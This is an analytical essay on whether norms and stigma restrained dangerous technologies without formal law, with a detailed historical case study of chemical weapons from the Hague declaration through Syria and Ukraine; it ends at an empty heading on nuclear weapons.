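# Whether norms and stigma have restrained dangerous technologies without formal law

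## What norms, taboos and stigma are, and how to tell whether they restrained anyone

When people who could build or use a dangerous technology hold back, it is often because a law forbids it, an enemy would respond in kind, or the technology does not work well enough to be worth the trouble. In other cases, historians and political scientists partly credit norms, which are shared expectations within a profession, among the public or between states about which conduct is acceptable. How much credit norms deserve is disputed, and the answer affects how much restraint to expect with technologies that legislators have not yet regulated.

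Most of the evidence comes from six technologies other than artificial intelligence (AI). Two are weapons, poison gas and the nuclear bomb. The other four come from biology: recombinant DNA (genes from one organism spliced into another), editing human embryos in ways their descendants would inherit, gain-of-function research (experiments that make a virus spread more easily or cause worse disease), and mirror life (still hypothetical organisms built from mirror images of the molecules in known life). The same question applies to the safety pledges AI companies have made since 2018 and to the 2026 effort to slow the most advanced AI.

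### Norms, taboos, stigma and law

A norm is a shared expectation about what the members of a group should or should not do, upheld by their approval and disapproval. *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (Finnemore and Sikkink, 1998) gives the usual definition in political science, a "standard of appropriate behavior for actors with a given identity". The sense of "should" is essential. Drivers keep to one side of the road because it would be foolish not to. McAdams and Rasmusen, in *Norms in Law and Economics*, would call this a convention if nobody attached any morality to it, and they reserve the word "norm" for behaviour that people also feel obliged to follow.

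A norm is also distinct from the behaviour it concerns. It is circular to treat the non-use of a weapon as proof of a norm and then use the norm to explain the non-use. Finnemore and Sikkink therefore look for norms in what people say, especially in the disapproval that follows a breach and the excuses given by whoever committed it. They give the example of American officials explaining why the United States had to keep using land mines in South Korea. The officials would not have needed to explain this if there had been no emerging norm against the mines.

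A taboo is a norm so strong that most people refuse even to weigh the benefits of breaking it. The political scientist Nina Tannenwald, who studies why no state has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, associates the word with absoluteness and unthinkingness in *The Nuclear Taboo* (1999). In *Stigmatizing the Bomb* (2005), she adds that the nuclear taboo is a bright line, meaning that everyone can tell whether someone has crossed it. Some supposed taboos may not meet this standard. *Atomic Aversion*, a survey experiment on Americans by Press, Sagan and Valentino, found only a weak aversion to nuclear use, and respondents judged mostly by military usefulness. This is evidence against a taboo among the American public, but it is weaker evidence about presidents and generals, whose deliberations are Tannenwald's main subject.

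Stigma is the loss of standing that a person, company or state suffers from being associated with a disapproved activity. It can also attach to a whole class of objects. In *A genealogy of the chemical weapons taboo*, Price (1995) begins by asking why chemical weapons, out of countless inventions in weaponry, are stigmatized as morally illegitimate.

Formal law consists of binding rules backed by a state or a treaty. Soft rules, such as a professional body's guidelines or the conditions a funding agency attaches to its grants, fall between law and mere opinion. A laboratory that ignores a guideline may lose its funding, but nobody goes to prison. A rough four-step scale helps compare cases: no rule, soft rule, unenforced law and enforced law. The lower a case is on the scale, the less of any restraint law can explain, and the more must be due to norms or something else. Norms and law are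 hard to separate at the third step, because an unenforced treaty gets much of its force from the disapproval a violator would meet.

Some cases do not fit neatly on one step. In 1982 the International Whaling Commission, through which states regulate whaling, voted for a moratorium (a temporary or conditional halt) on commercial hunts. Members could opt out by lodging an objection, as Norway did. By the end of the decade no state was whaling commercially, but this is not a clear case of a norm working without enforcement, because some enforcement came from outside the treaty. The United States had laws that let it ban seafood imports from countries that undermined fishery agreements, and Deitelhoff and Zimmermann (2013), in *Things We Lost in the Fire*, describe how it threatened to use them against Japan and the Soviet Union.

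### How a norm restrains

Restraint means not developing or using a technology that an actor could have pursued and had reason to want. A norm can produce restraint in three ways.

One route is the actor's own aversion. A scientist who thinks an experiment is wrong will not do it even if no one would ever find out. Much of this aversion comes from professional training. Finnemore and Sikkink note that training teaches people to value certain things above others, so doctors learn to put life first, while soldiers learn to sacrifice it for strategic goals. But aversion varies from person to person, and a newcomer from outside the profession may have none.

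Norms can also restrain people through fear of how others will react. An actor without scruples may still fear losing colleagues' respect, facing a boycott, or becoming diplomatically isolated. This fear restrains actors only to the extent that they expect to be found out.

The last is refusal by gatekeepers, the funders, journals, suppliers and employers whose cooperation a project needs. Refusal can stop even an actor who has neither scruples nor fear, for example because nobody will sell them the materials. Gatekeepers often apply the standards of their own profession. According to studies that Finnemore and Sikkink cite, the many economists at the World Bank resisted projects aimed at poverty and basic needs because they could not justify them as "good economics".

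A simple inequality puts the first two routes together. An actor holds back when

B < A + qS

where B is the benefit of going ahead, A the actor's own aversion, q the chance of exposure and S the sanction that would follow, with B, A and S in the same units. Take a laboratory that values a forbidden experiment at 10. Its director's qualms count for 2, exposure would cost 12 in lost grants and reputation, and the chance of exposure is one half. The right-hand side is 2 + 0.5 × 12 = 8, which is less than 10, so the laboratory goes ahead. For the norm to hold, q has to exceed (B − A)/S = 8/12, or about 67%. Better monitoring that raised q to 75% would bring the right-hand side to 11 and stop the experiment. If a rival's progress then pushed the benefit up to 16, even certain exposure would not be enough, since 2 + 12 is only 14.

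Gatekeepers instead lower the benefit the actor can expect. Suppose a single supplier makes an indispensable ingredient and refuses four customers in five. With q back at one half, the expected benefit falls from 10 to 2, far below 8, the level it must fall below to deter the laboratory. Now suppose there are ten suppliers, each independently refusing four times in five. The chance that at least one will sell is about 89%, so the expected benefit is 8.9 and the laboratory goes ahead. Refusal is effective when the gatekeepers are few or act together.

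Someone who holds a taboo does not make this calculation at all. In the symbols, A is so large that no realistic B comes near it. An ordinary norm should give way as the temptation to break it grows, while a taboo should not, and in principle we can observe that difference.

The inequality also shows why it is hard to tell whether a norm caused restraint. S includes prison and enemy retaliation as well as disgrace, and B is low for a technology that does not work. An outside observer who sees restraint can infer only that the right-hand side was larger than the left. The terms are also not independent. A politician may treat public anger as a practical political penalty, even though the public is angry only because it holds the norm.

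### How norms spread and how they weaken

One old explanation for why norms exist is that they get groups out of situations in which everyone ends up worse off by acting sensibly on their own. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* traces a version of this explanation to Edna Ullman-Margalit, who argued in 1977 that such a situation generates the norm that solves it. This explains why a group needs a norm better than it explains how the group gets one, since many groups never get out of these situations.

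Finnemore and Sikkink describe norms as emerging and spreading in a life cycle. It begins with norm entrepreneurs, people with strong views about proper conduct who try to persuade others, usually from an organisation that gives them a platform. The rule that armies must spare medical staff and the wounded goes back to Henry Dunant, a Genevan banker who saw the battle of Solferino in 1859 and helped found what became the Red Cross. If the entrepreneurs win over enough states, the norm reaches a tipping point and then cascades. Governments then adopt it without much pressure at home, because they want to look legitimate, conform, and be well thought of. The last stage is internalization, when people take the norm for granted and stop discussing it.

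Women's suffrage fits the pattern. After the Seneca Falls convention of 1848, it took until 1930 for twenty states to give women the vote, but some 48 more did so in the next twenty years. The ban on land mines spread faster. About 60 states backed it by May 1997, and by Finnemore and Sikkink's count 124 had joined the treaty in December. They put the usual threshold for a norm to cascade at about a third of all states, and add that it matters which ones. A state is critical if the norm's purpose would fail without it, so support from France and Britain, which both made land mines, counted for more than support from a country with none. The norm cascaded even though the United States stayed out.

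The one-third threshold has two limits when applied to a technology. First, it is an observed regularity, and Finnemore and Sikkink say that nobody has a theory of why tipping happens or how to predict it. Second, it comes from a population of states. Where only twelve laboratories or five companies have the relevant skill, nearly all of them are critical to the norm's success, so a count of supporters means little. Some campaigns also never reach the tipping point. The temperance movement did not, though many of its organisers also campaigned successfully for suffrage.

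Norms can also erode. The signs are more frequent breaches, weaker reactions to them, and open denial that the norm applies. Some scholars hold that any public challenge also weakens a norm, but Deitelhoff and Zimmermann disagree. They distinguish disputes over a norm's validity, in which one side denies that it should bind anyone, from disputes over its application. In disputes over application, both sides accept that the norm binds them but disagree about whether it covers the case at hand and what it requires.

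Their example of the milder kind is the responsibility to protect, a principle UN members adopted in 2005. Under it, a state must shield its population from genocide and similar crimes, and other states must step in if it fails. After a cyclone struck Myanmar and the ruling generals turned away foreign help, the French foreign minister proposed invoking the principle, but other governments refused. The dispute clarified the norm by establishing that a natural disaster is not normally grounds for invoking it.

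On their account, disputes over validity do more damage than disputes over application, because people recognise a breach only while they share the obligation behind it. Once they no longer share it, violators need no excuse, others stop denouncing them, and non-compliance spreads. In terms of the inequality, a dispute over application leaves the sanction in place and may raise the chance of exposure, since violations of a more precise rule are easier to detect. A successful challenge to the norm's validity lowers both A and S.

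Whaling shows how a dispute over how a norm applies can become a dispute over the norm itself. At first, Japan argued hard that its catches fell within the moratorium's exemption for science. From the 1990s the whaling states, and some Caribbean and African governments with little interest in whales, attacked the ban itself, partly on the grounds that Western environmentalists were deciding what the rest of the world may eat. In 2006 they passed a resolution against it in the International Whaling Commission. Hunting stayed small for some time. Norway and Iceland together took 516 minke whales in 2012, and Deitelhoff and Zimmermann concluded that the norm's validity had weakened before compliance did. Japan left the commission in 2019 and resumed commercial whaling.

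A later book, *International Norm Disputes* (Zimmermann, Deitelhoff and colleagues, 2023), compared six cases, including torture, privateering and the slave trade. It found that norms tended to weaken when challengers contested the validity of their core claims, and to stay robust when the dispute concerned their application and did not become permanent. Six cases are few, and the cause may partly run the other way, since opponents have more reason to attack a norm openly when it is already weak. The two kinds of dispute are also hard to separate in practice. A state that wants an exemption for every whale it hunts is formally disputing how the norm applies, but the effect is close to disputing its validity. A norm that has faced only disputes over application can also have its validity challenged later. *Failure through Consensus Building* (Jarvis, 2025) reports that by 2025 the validity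 of the responsibility to protect had come under intense scrutiny as mass atrocities continued.

### Five tests

In *The Rules We Live By*, Bicchieri sets out the sceptic's case against using norms to explain behaviour. People only sometimes behave as the prevailing norms require. If the same norm is in place when they comply and when they do not, the sceptic argues, there is no reason to suppose that it had anything to do with either.

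The difficulty is worse with dangerous technologies, because the task is usually to explain why something did not happen. There is no event to date and often no decision to examine, and if someone breaks a norm in secret, outsiders will see what looks like restraint. Tannenwald points out that the non-use of nuclear weapons in the Cold War coincided with the absence of conventional war between the great powers and with an accepted division of Europe, either of which might explain it. She also gives some role to luck.

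A crisis that passes without a weapon being used is only weak evidence of a norm against using it. Suppose that leaders who recognise no norm would use the weapon in one serious crisis out of five, and that leaders under a norm would use it in one out of twenty. The chance that a crisis passes without use is then 80% without a norm and 95% with one, so each such crisis multiplies the odds that there is a norm by only 0.95/0.80, or about 1.2. Four such crises, if they are independent, roughly double the odds. A single use would cut the odds to a quarter of what they were before it.

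Restraint alone is weak evidence that a norm was at work, so the case for a norm needs other evidence. Five questions cover most of that evidence.

1. Was someone able and tempted? A country that neither makes nor wants land mines shows no restraint by renouncing them. Tannenwald chose four wars in which the United States could have used nuclear weapons without fear of a nuclear reply, so that the opportunity was real.

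2. Do deterrence, uselessness, cost or law explain the restraint as well? In the Second World War the European armies held stocks of gas and left them unused on the battlefield, but each side also expected the other to retaliate, so the fact of non-use fits deterrence as well as it fits a taboo. Sometimes two causes would each have been enough, and then there is no clean way of dividing the credit.

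3. Did the norm enter the decision, on the record? Tannenwald looks for what she calls "taboo talk" in minutes, memoirs and interviews. It takes two forms. Officials may treat the norm as a cost, because allies or voters would be outraged, or they may say that the act is simply wrong. She also asks who bore the burden of proof, those who wanted to use the weapon or those who objected. A realist would reply that such talk is cheap. Her answer is that officials who resented the constraint and wanted to be rid of it spoke of it too, and they had no motive to invent it. Silence is harder to interpret. Nobody mentions a norm that does not exist, and nobody mentions one that everybody takes for granted.

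4. How did others react to a breach? Condemnation is a sign of life, and so is an excuse from the violator. Deitelhoff and Zimmermann think that a state that breaks the ban on torture may even strengthen it, if it pleads an exception or if other states protest. Indifference is the bad sign, though not always a final one: as *How Norms Die*, an essay on torture and assassination in American security policy, observes, norms can lie latent and return.

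5. What would probably have happened without the norm? This is the question that matters most, and the one with the least direct evidence. The best that a historian can usually do is to compare similar situations with and without the norm. Tannenwald includes Japan in 1945, when no stigma yet attached to atomic bombs and those who doubted the wisdom of dropping them had to make their case, and sets it beside Korea five years later, when American leaders felt some inhibition. Other things had changed in those five years, however. The Soviet Union had tested a bomb of its own in 1949, and the American chiefs of staff thought their stockpile too small to spend in Asia. Tannenwald's claim for the taboo is accordingly a modest one: it made nuclear use less likely, and an account that leaves it out does not explain the whole pattern.

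## Chemical weapons

Chemical weapons injure or kill with toxic substances. The older ones include chlorine and phosgene, which damage the lungs, and mustard agent, which blisters the skin and airways. Nerve agents such as sarin came later and kill in much smaller doses. Gas killed about 85,000 soldiers in the First World War, according to Swissinfo's *A century of chemical warfare*. In the Second World War the main powers held larger stocks but almost never used them against one another. An international agreement forbade gas in both wars, so a legal ban alone cannot explain the difference.

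### A ban without enforcement

At The Hague in 1899, a group of states promised not to use projectiles designed to spread "asphyxiating or deleterious gases" (quoted in NDU Press, 2020). Nobody had yet built such a shell, and Price and Tannenwald argue in *Norms and Deterrence* that the delegates accepted the ban largely because they thought it unimportant. The ban applied only to wars among the signatories and lapsed if a non-signatory joined in. When German troops began large-scale gas warfare near Ypres in April 1915, they released chlorine from cylinders, which were not projectiles. Germany also argued that gas was no crueller than shattering soldiers with artillery. Von Hippel (2022) reports that by the end of the war, a quarter of the shells that both sides fired contained chemicals.

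Price and Tannenwald think luck played a large part in the ban's return after the war. In the United States and Britain, chemical companies wanted protective tariffs and the armies' gas departments wanted to survive, so both exaggerated what gas could do. Their campaign backfired by reviving efforts to outlaw gas. At the 1921–22 naval conference in Washington, a subcommittee of experts advised treating gas like any other weapon. The American secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, pushed through a complete ban on first use anyway, and the other delegates went along partly because it seemed only to repeat earlier promises. The Washington treaty never came into force, but its clause on gas became the basis of the Geneva Protocol of 1925.

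The Protocol forbade the use of chemical and biological weapons in war. It let states make and store them and provided for no inspectors or penalties, and many parties reserved the right to reply in kind. The United States signed it, but the army's Chemical Warfare Service and its allies in Congress and industry helped block ratification, and the country did not join until 1975. Japan had also signed without ratifying. The Protocol therefore did not bind the United States during the Second World War, and although it bound Britain and Germany, nobody enforced it.

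### Fear of retaliation

According to the historian Barton Bernstein's *Why We Didn't Use Poison Gas in World War II* (American Heritage, 1985), the United States produced about 135,000 tons of chemical agents during the war, Germany 70,000, Britain 40,000 and Japan 7,500. Of these four, only Japan used gas repeatedly in battle, in China. Price and Tannenwald report a near-consensus among historians on three reasons for the restraint elsewhere: each side had threatened to retaliate, governments and the public found gas abhorrent, and the armed forces were not ready to use it. Historians disagree about how much weight each reason deserves.

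At one end of the debate, Lewis (2013), a British politician who had studied wartime planning, gives all the credit to mutual deterrence and virtually none to the Protocol in *Churchill and Gas*, a letter to *The Times*. Official papers from the war contain plenty of support for his view. The War Cabinet's *Plans for Employment of Gas from the Air in Retaliation* (1940) records Churchill's instruction in September 1940 that Britain "should never begin, but we must be able to reply". In May 1942 he warned that Britain would answer a German gas attack on Russia as if it were an attack on Britain. The next month, *Statement by President Roosevelt on June 5, 1942* (Roosevelt, 1942) promised "retaliation in kind and in full measure" if Japan went on using gas in China.

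The German nerve agents fit this explanation well. Gerhard Schrader, a chemist looking for insecticides, discovered the lethal effects of tabun in December 1936 and made sarin two years later. The Allies had no such weapons and did not know that Germany had them. In May 1943 Hitler discussed using gas against the advancing Soviet forces with Otto Ambros, a chemist who had overseen the tabun factory. According to von Hippel, Ambros advised against striking first because the Allies could make more gas. Hitler answered that only Germany had tabun, but Ambros persuaded him that the Allies had it too. Ambros was wrong, possibly because he had noticed that American journals had stopped publishing work on related chemicals. Censors had withheld that work to protect research on the insecticide DDT. If this account is right, neither man raised a moral objection, and Germany left its most lethal gas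 unused because it feared retaliation, though the Allies had no nerve agents to retaliate with.

Richard Price, in a 1995 article on the taboo and his 1997 book *The Chemical Weapons Taboo*, does not deny that states feared retaliation, but asks why that fear kept them from using gas. He and Tannenwald point out that each side also had reason to fear retaliation for incendiary raids and submarine attacks on merchant shipping, yet carried out both. They argue that decades of public condemnation had set gas apart, so that using it crossed a recognised threshold that dropping a larger bomb did not. Without that history, they think, armies would probably have made gas part of their ordinary equipment.

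They also point to places where retaliation was not a threat, above all the Pacific, where Japanese soldiers were dug into caves and tunnels and gas would have been very effective. But Bernstein reports that in December 1943, after American forces suffered more than 3,400 casualties in four days at Tarawa, the head of the Chemical Warfare Service asked to use gas against Japan, which had little ability to retaliate. The army refused because Germany might then gas the troops who were about to land in France. Deterrence in Europe therefore protected Japan as well until Germany surrendered.

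### Roosevelt's pledge and Churchill's memorandum

That protection ended on 8 May 1945. Three weeks later General George Marshall, the army chief of staff, proposed to the secretary of war that American troops use gas, possibly mustard, on the last pockets of Japanese resistance. He saw no reason to think gas less humane than phosphorus or flamethrowers. General Douglas MacArthur, who commanded in the Pacific, agreed, and army planners wrote a paper supporting the proposal.

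The obstacle was Roosevelt's promise of June 1943, when he said that chemical weapons were "outlawed by the general opinion of civilized mankind" and that the United States would in no circumstances use them first. The country had not ratified the Protocol, so he could cite only general opinion as having outlawed them. *Pressing at the Limits* recounts that the same statement threatened retaliation against any state that used gas, so it combined the norm with a deterrent. Bernstein finds that Roosevelt's known opposition discouraged some planners from studying gas seriously. When Marshall raised the idea in 1945, Admiral William Leahy, the president's chief of staff, replied sharply that Roosevelt had ruled it out. Marshall seems never to have taken the proposal to Truman.

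This is the best evidence that a norm restrained a major power, because the United States could have used gas, was tempted to, faced little risk of retaliation, and had no treaty obligation not to. But the opportunity lasted only about three months, and the army wanted gas chiefly for an invasion planned for November, which never took place. Public opposition also weakened as casualties mounted. Around the time of Tarawa about 75 percent of Americans opposed using gas first, but by mid-1945 nearly 40 percent were in favour, so the public's objection looks more like an ordinary norm than a taboo. Bernstein thinks Truman might have given way if the war had gone on.

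British records give Price's argument less support. In June 1944 Germany began launching V-1 flying bombs at England, and on 6 July Churchill asked his chiefs of staff for "a cold-blooded calculation" of whether using gas would benefit Britain. He thought it absurd to consider morality, since everyone had used gas in the last war without complaint from the Church, while the bombing of open cities, then forbidden, had become routine. He wrote that it was "simply a question of fashion changing". The chiefs replied on 26 July and, according to Lewis, argued against gas on military grounds alone. They said it would take aircraft away from more effective bombing, would not be decisive, and would probably lead Germany to retaliate against England and perhaps against prisoners of war. Churchill gave way on 29 July, complaining that he could not prevail against "the parsons and the warriors at the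 same time".

Lewis concludes that the military decided the matter, and the reasons given in its report support him. Churchill plainly held no taboo against gas, but his memorandum is some evidence that others did. He proposed to use gas only if it was a matter of life or death or would shorten the war by a year, a stricter condition than anyone was setting for incendiary raids. He also asked that sensible people do the study and not "psalm-singing uniformed defeatists", so he expected moral objections from within the armed forces. The burden of proof was on Churchill, as the one proposing gas, and Tannenwald counts this among the signs of a taboo.

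### Armies that disliked gas

Between the wars, diplomats and the public condemned gas, submarine attacks on merchant ships and the bombing of civilians. In 1939 Britain and Germany hoped to limit all three, but only the limit on gas lasted. In *Military Culture and Inadvertent Escalation in World War II*, Legro (1994) attributes the difference to military culture, meaning the beliefs within an armed service about the best way to fight. The German navy regarded attacks on trade as central to war at sea, and Britain's Royal Air Force had built itself around strategic bombing. No service that controlled gas gave it similar importance.

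Regular officers in the British army tended to look down on technical specialists, and they remembered the First World War as a time when civilian chemists had interfered and gas had complicated the battlefield. The air force saw more of a role for gas but preferred to spend its money on explosives and incendiaries. German doctrine relied on fast, deep advances by commanders who made their own decisions. Gas suited this poorly because it clogged supply lines, produced casualties who needed long care, and required central control.

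Legro's best evidence is how each side reacted to accidents. When German aircraft bombed London by mistake in August 1940, Britain bombed Berlin. But when Polish troops used mustard gas to defend the Jaslo bridge in September 1939 and killed several Germans, the German army assumed that the Polish high command had not ordered it, and a general stopped the foreign ministry from using the incident as propaganda. In 1941 German units sent five reports of Soviet gas attacks. Twelve soldiers had mustard wounds, but the military leadership conceded only that the Soviets had perhaps dropped a single gas bomb. The worst accident came in December 1943, when a German air raid on the Italian port of Bari hit an American ship carrying 2,000 mustard bombs. The mustard injured at least 617 servicemen and killed 83 of them, according to von Hippel, and it killed an unknown number of civilians. The Allies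 censored reports of the cause.

These reactions are hard to explain if the two sides were merely waiting for an excuse, but they do not show why the officers disliked gas. Most of the reasons Legro gives are professional and practical. In a later chapter, *Why Were Chemical Weapons Not Used in World War II?* (Legro 2000), he writes that the German army had no qualms about gas, and he stresses that many of the newest agents were not ready for delivery, that raw materials were running short, and that conventional attacks had succeeded early on. Price and Tannenwald answer that the lack of preparation itself needs explaining, and they attribute much of it to legal and moral opposition between the wars. Both explanations could be true of Britain, where the army already found gas a nuisance and had little reason to fight public opinion for it.

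### Whether gas is worth using

The military historian Bret Devereaux argues in *Collections* (2020), a series on his blog ACOUP, that the strongest armies gave up chemical weapons because the weapons do not work well enough. He regards the argument over morality as largely beside the point. Gas has some effect, he says, but usually less than the same weight of high explosive. A mask and protective suit costing about $500 can protect a soldier from gas, but nothing a soldier can wear will stop a one-ton bomb. Members of a Japanese cult killed 12 people when they released about five litres of sarin in the crowded Tokyo subway in 1995, but attacking an army in the open would take tons of it.

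Modern armies also try to win by moving faster than the enemy can respond, but mustard gas lingers and blocks the attacker's path too. The New Republic's *Poison Gas in War*, written during the Second World War, made the same point about the German advance into Russia. Nerve agents disperse faster but are expensive and hard to store. Gas is therefore most useful to weak armies fighting other weak armies. Iraq began using it in the 1980s, when its attempts at mobile warfare had failed and Iranian infantry were attacking in waves. In Syria, the government was short of troops and modern bombs and used gas mainly against besieged civilians who had no protection.

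Devereaux's comparison of chemical weapons with land mines and cluster munitions deserves the most weight. The United States and Russia stayed out of the treaties banning land mines and cluster munitions, yet agreed to destroy their chemical stocks. He argues that if moral feeling had driven these decisions, it would be odd for it to apply only to the weapon they needed least. He infers that states ban weapons only once the great powers have no use for them.

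Devereaux's account of the Second World War is less secure. He doubts that the combatants ever found a situation in which gas was advantageous, but Marshall and MacArthur believed they had. Bernstein, replying to a reader in *Poison Gas*, wrote that the practical difficulties did not seem to have worried the two generals, perhaps because they planned to drop the gas from the air well before troops moved in. An American army expert judged after the war that German gas could have delayed the landings in France by six months. Other senior officers shared Devereaux's low opinion of gas. Admiral Ernest King, the head of the navy, rated it below high explosive "hit for hit and pound for pound".

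Devereaux also grants that a state that uses gas loses diplomatic support and may demoralise its own troops. His account therefore allows the norm some influence, because a small penalty is enough to deter states from using a weapon that offers little advantage. The case cannot show that disapproval would also stop an army from using a weapon it badly needed.

### Whom the norm protected

Italy was a party to the Geneva Protocol when it used gas against Ethiopia in 1935–36. It argued in its defence that Ethiopia had shown itself unworthy of "the rank of a civilized nation". Japan carried out between 375 and 2,000 chemical attacks in China from 1937 to 1945 and killed tens of thousands of people, according to *Reviving Chemical Weapons Accountability in a Multipolar World*, a CSIS essay. No Japanese official was prosecuted for these attacks after the war.

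Britain was reluctant to acknowledge gas attacks by Italy and Japan. In 1940 the War Office heard that Italy might use gas in Ethiopia again and told its commander in the Middle East not to publicize any such attack. In 1942 it ignored strong evidence of Japanese gas attacks in China, fearing that a response would bring gas warfare to India. Legro notes that the chiefs of staff still refused to accept the evidence in 1944, when India was no longer in danger. Roosevelt warned Japan publicly but treated later attacks as the decisions of local commanders. In 1944, after years of gas attacks in China, Japan assured the United States that it would not use gas if the Americans did not (US State Department, *Assurance by the Japanese Government that it would not use poison gas*).

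The Allies threatened to retaliate only for gas attacks on members of their coalition. When a small group in the United States urged Roosevelt to threaten Germany with gas unless it stopped gassing Europe's Jews, the Joint Chiefs of Staff replied that the matter was not their responsibility. The norm applied to gas as a weapon between armies and did not protect the people Germany murdered with gas in the camps.

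Zach Dorfman observes in the Carnegie Council's *The Living Legacy of WWI* (2018) that after 1918, the weaker people were, the more likely a state was to use gas on them. Deterrence would explain this, since Ethiopia could not reply in kind. So would Price's account, in which the ban developed as a rule among states that considered themselves civilised. The Hague declaration applied only between its signatories, and Senator David Reed objected to the Geneva Protocol in the Senate debate because it would stop the United States from gassing "the next savage race" it fought. The American decision in 1945 helps separate the two explanations. Japan could hardly retaliate, and many Americans would not have considered it a civilised nation, yet Roosevelt's pledge protected it. By the end of the war, at least one government was treating the rule as a limit on its own conduct, whoever the enemy was.

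### From Iraq to Syria

Iraq broke the norm more thoroughly in the 1980s than any state had since the First World War. It used gas against Iranian troops throughout much of the Iran-Iraq War and against its own Kurdish citizens, about 5,000 of whom died in the town of Halabja in March 1988. The UN Security Council condemned the use of gas but imposed no sanctions for it. Iraq admitted using gas only in the last year of the war, and even then it said it supported the general ban and was defending its territory. Its foreign minister told foreign critics that they lived "on a civilized continent" and saw these things differently.

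The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 made the law much stronger. It forbids states to develop, produce, store or use chemical weapons, and it created a body of inspectors, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). By December 2025 the Convention had 193 parties, and SIPRI's *Chemical weapons and security threats* confirms that the last declared stockpile was destroyed in 2023. It is harder to say how much of any restraint since 1997, when the Convention came into force, was due to the norm, because a state that has destroyed its stocks under inspection cannot use them on impulse, even if it has no objection to using them.

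Syria had not joined the Convention when a sarin attack killed more than 1,400 people in Ghouta, near Damascus, in August 2013. Outside powers responded very differently than they had to Halabja. The United States threatened air strikes, and under a US-Russian agreement, Syria joined the Convention and gave up the stocks it declared. Price (2013), in *The World's Red Line*, remarks that gas provoked outside powers to act when more than 100,000 casualties had not. German, in *The Chemical Weapons Convention and Norm Enforcement*, attributes the change to the Convention. If so, the Convention worked partly by raising expectations, because it did not yet legally bind Syria.

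The attacks continued. Jakob reports in *Allegations of and reactions to chemical weapon use* that by September 2023 the OPCW's fact-finding mission had investigated 71 allegations and confirmed the use of chlorine in 14 instances, mustard in three and sarin in three. The mission determines whether chemical weapons were used but has no mandate to name those responsible. A second OPCW team has that mandate, and in January 2023 it found reasonable grounds to believe that the Syrian air force had carried out the chlorine attack on Douma in April 2018.

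Other governments did respond, but unevenly. The United States fired missiles at a Syrian air base in 2017, and Britain and France joined a second round of strikes in 2018. Members of the Convention suspended Syria's voting rights in 2021, and in November 2023 they recommended restricting exports of certain chemicals and equipment to Syria, by 69 votes to 10 with 45 abstentions. By then President Assad had won back most of the country, and Syria had returned to the Arab League. The CSIS essay warns that other governments could learn from this. Assad fell in December 2024, for reasons that had little to do with chemical weapons, and SIPRI reports that the new government has promised to help dismantle what remains of the programme.

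### Poisonings and the war in Ukraine

States have used nerve agents for assassination. North Korean agents killed Kim Jong Un's half-brother with VX at Kuala Lumpur airport in 2017. In 2018 someone poisoned the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal and his daughter in England with Novichok, a nerve agent of Soviet origin, and Britain held Russia responsible. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Erosion of the Norm of Using Chemical Weapons* counts both attacks among the signs that the norm is eroding. The OPCW began examining the Skripal case soon after Britain asked. War on the Rocks contrasts this with the OPCW's passivity over alleged chemical attacks in Sudan, which suggests that the response still depends on who the victim is.

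Most of the allegations in Ukraine concern riot-control agents, irritants such as tear gas whose effects normally pass soon after exposure. The Convention lets police use them but forbids them as a method of warfare. Russian troops allegedly drop them into trenches to drive soldiers into the open and then kill them with conventional weapons.

OPCW laboratories have confirmed the presence of CS, a common tear gas, in grenades and in soil and plant samples from the front in Ukraine. The three reports of these findings, published in 2024 and 2025, do not identify who used it. Ukraine and other governments attribute its use to Russia. In 2024 the United States concluded that Russia had also used chloropicrin, a choking agent from the First World War, and in 2025 Dutch and German intelligence called Russia's use of chemicals "standardized and commonplace". The University of Navarra's *The Use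 of Riot Control Agents* (2026) describes these findings and notes that Russia denies the allegations.

The highest count comes from Ukraine's armed forces, which had recorded around 13,000 cases since the full-scale invasion began in 2022, according to Tsybulska's 2026 opinion article *Russia's chemical weapons may get out of control if we do nothing*. The OPCW has tested samples from only a few incidents, so the figure counts reports by Ukrainian units, not confirmed attacks. Even if only a fraction of the reports were accurate, the use of irritants would be routine. The norm against chemical weapons may erode this way, since a commander can tell himself that tear gas is not really poison gas. The United States made a similar argument when it used tear gas in Vietnam.

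### What denials show

Price (2013), in *Taboo or Not Taboo*, argued that the attack on Ghouta was reinforcing the norm, because both sides in Syria denied responsibility and so implied that no legitimate government would do such a thing. In BackStory's *Rules of Engagement*, he says similarly that earlier violators helped to mark their actions as aberrant by refusing to admit them. The contrast with the early twentieth century supports him. Germany in 1915 and Senator Reed in the 1920s openly defended gas as no worse than shells and bayonets, or even more humane. No government argues that today, so the core of the norm has not faced the kind of challenge that Deitelhoff and Zimmermann consider most damaging.

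A denial shows that the violator expects to lose something by confessing, but not that it is averse to the act. Violators also use denials to make exposure less likely. Syria backed its denials by refusing a visa to a leading inspector and leaving questions about its stocks unanswered for years. In some cases a state may even want people to suspect it. The Foreign Policy Research Institute regards the killing at Kuala Lumpur airport as a deliberate message, which would require that people could guess who sent it.

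Denials are therefore good evidence that governments still recognise the norm, but not that it restrains them. In May 2023 a Russian battalion commander claimed to have dropped grenades containing chemical agents on Ukrainian soldiers. One officer's claim does not establish government policy, but if officials began to talk that way instead of denying chemical weapons use, the norm would be much weaker than the number of incidents alone suggests.

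### The five tests

Restraint is stronger evidence of a norm when the states that held back were able and tempted to use the weapon. In the Second World War, Britain, Germany and the United States were able to use gas, and each had senior figures who wanted to. Temptation is harder to show after the Cold War, when the great powers were giving up a weapon for which they saw little use.

Explanations other than norms are strong in all but one case. Deterrence and military distaste for chemical weapons would probably have kept Britain and Germany from using them against each other even without a norm. The exception is the United States in the summer of 1945, a period of three months.

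The evidence on whether the norm played a part in the decision differs by country. Roosevelt and Leahy invoked the norm, and Churchill complained about it. It does not appear in von Hippel's account of Hitler's discussion with Ambros or, if Lewis is right, in the British chiefs' report.

Reactions to breaches ranged from Britain's silence about chemical attacks in China to the threat of war after the Ghouta attack. They depended heavily on who the victim was and how much other governments needed the violator, and they did not grow steadily stronger over time.

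The history of submarine warfare and bombing partly shows what would have happened without the norm. People condemned those methods too, but the condemnation failed where a navy or an air force had built its plans around them. Gas had no advocate with that kind of power. The norm may have helped keep it that way between the wars by discouraging officers from building careers around gas, and it probably influenced decisions in Washington in 1945. It did much less to protect Ethiopians, Chinese, Iranians, Kurds and Syrians, whose attackers wanted gas more and had less to fear from using it.

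## Nuclear weapons since 1945

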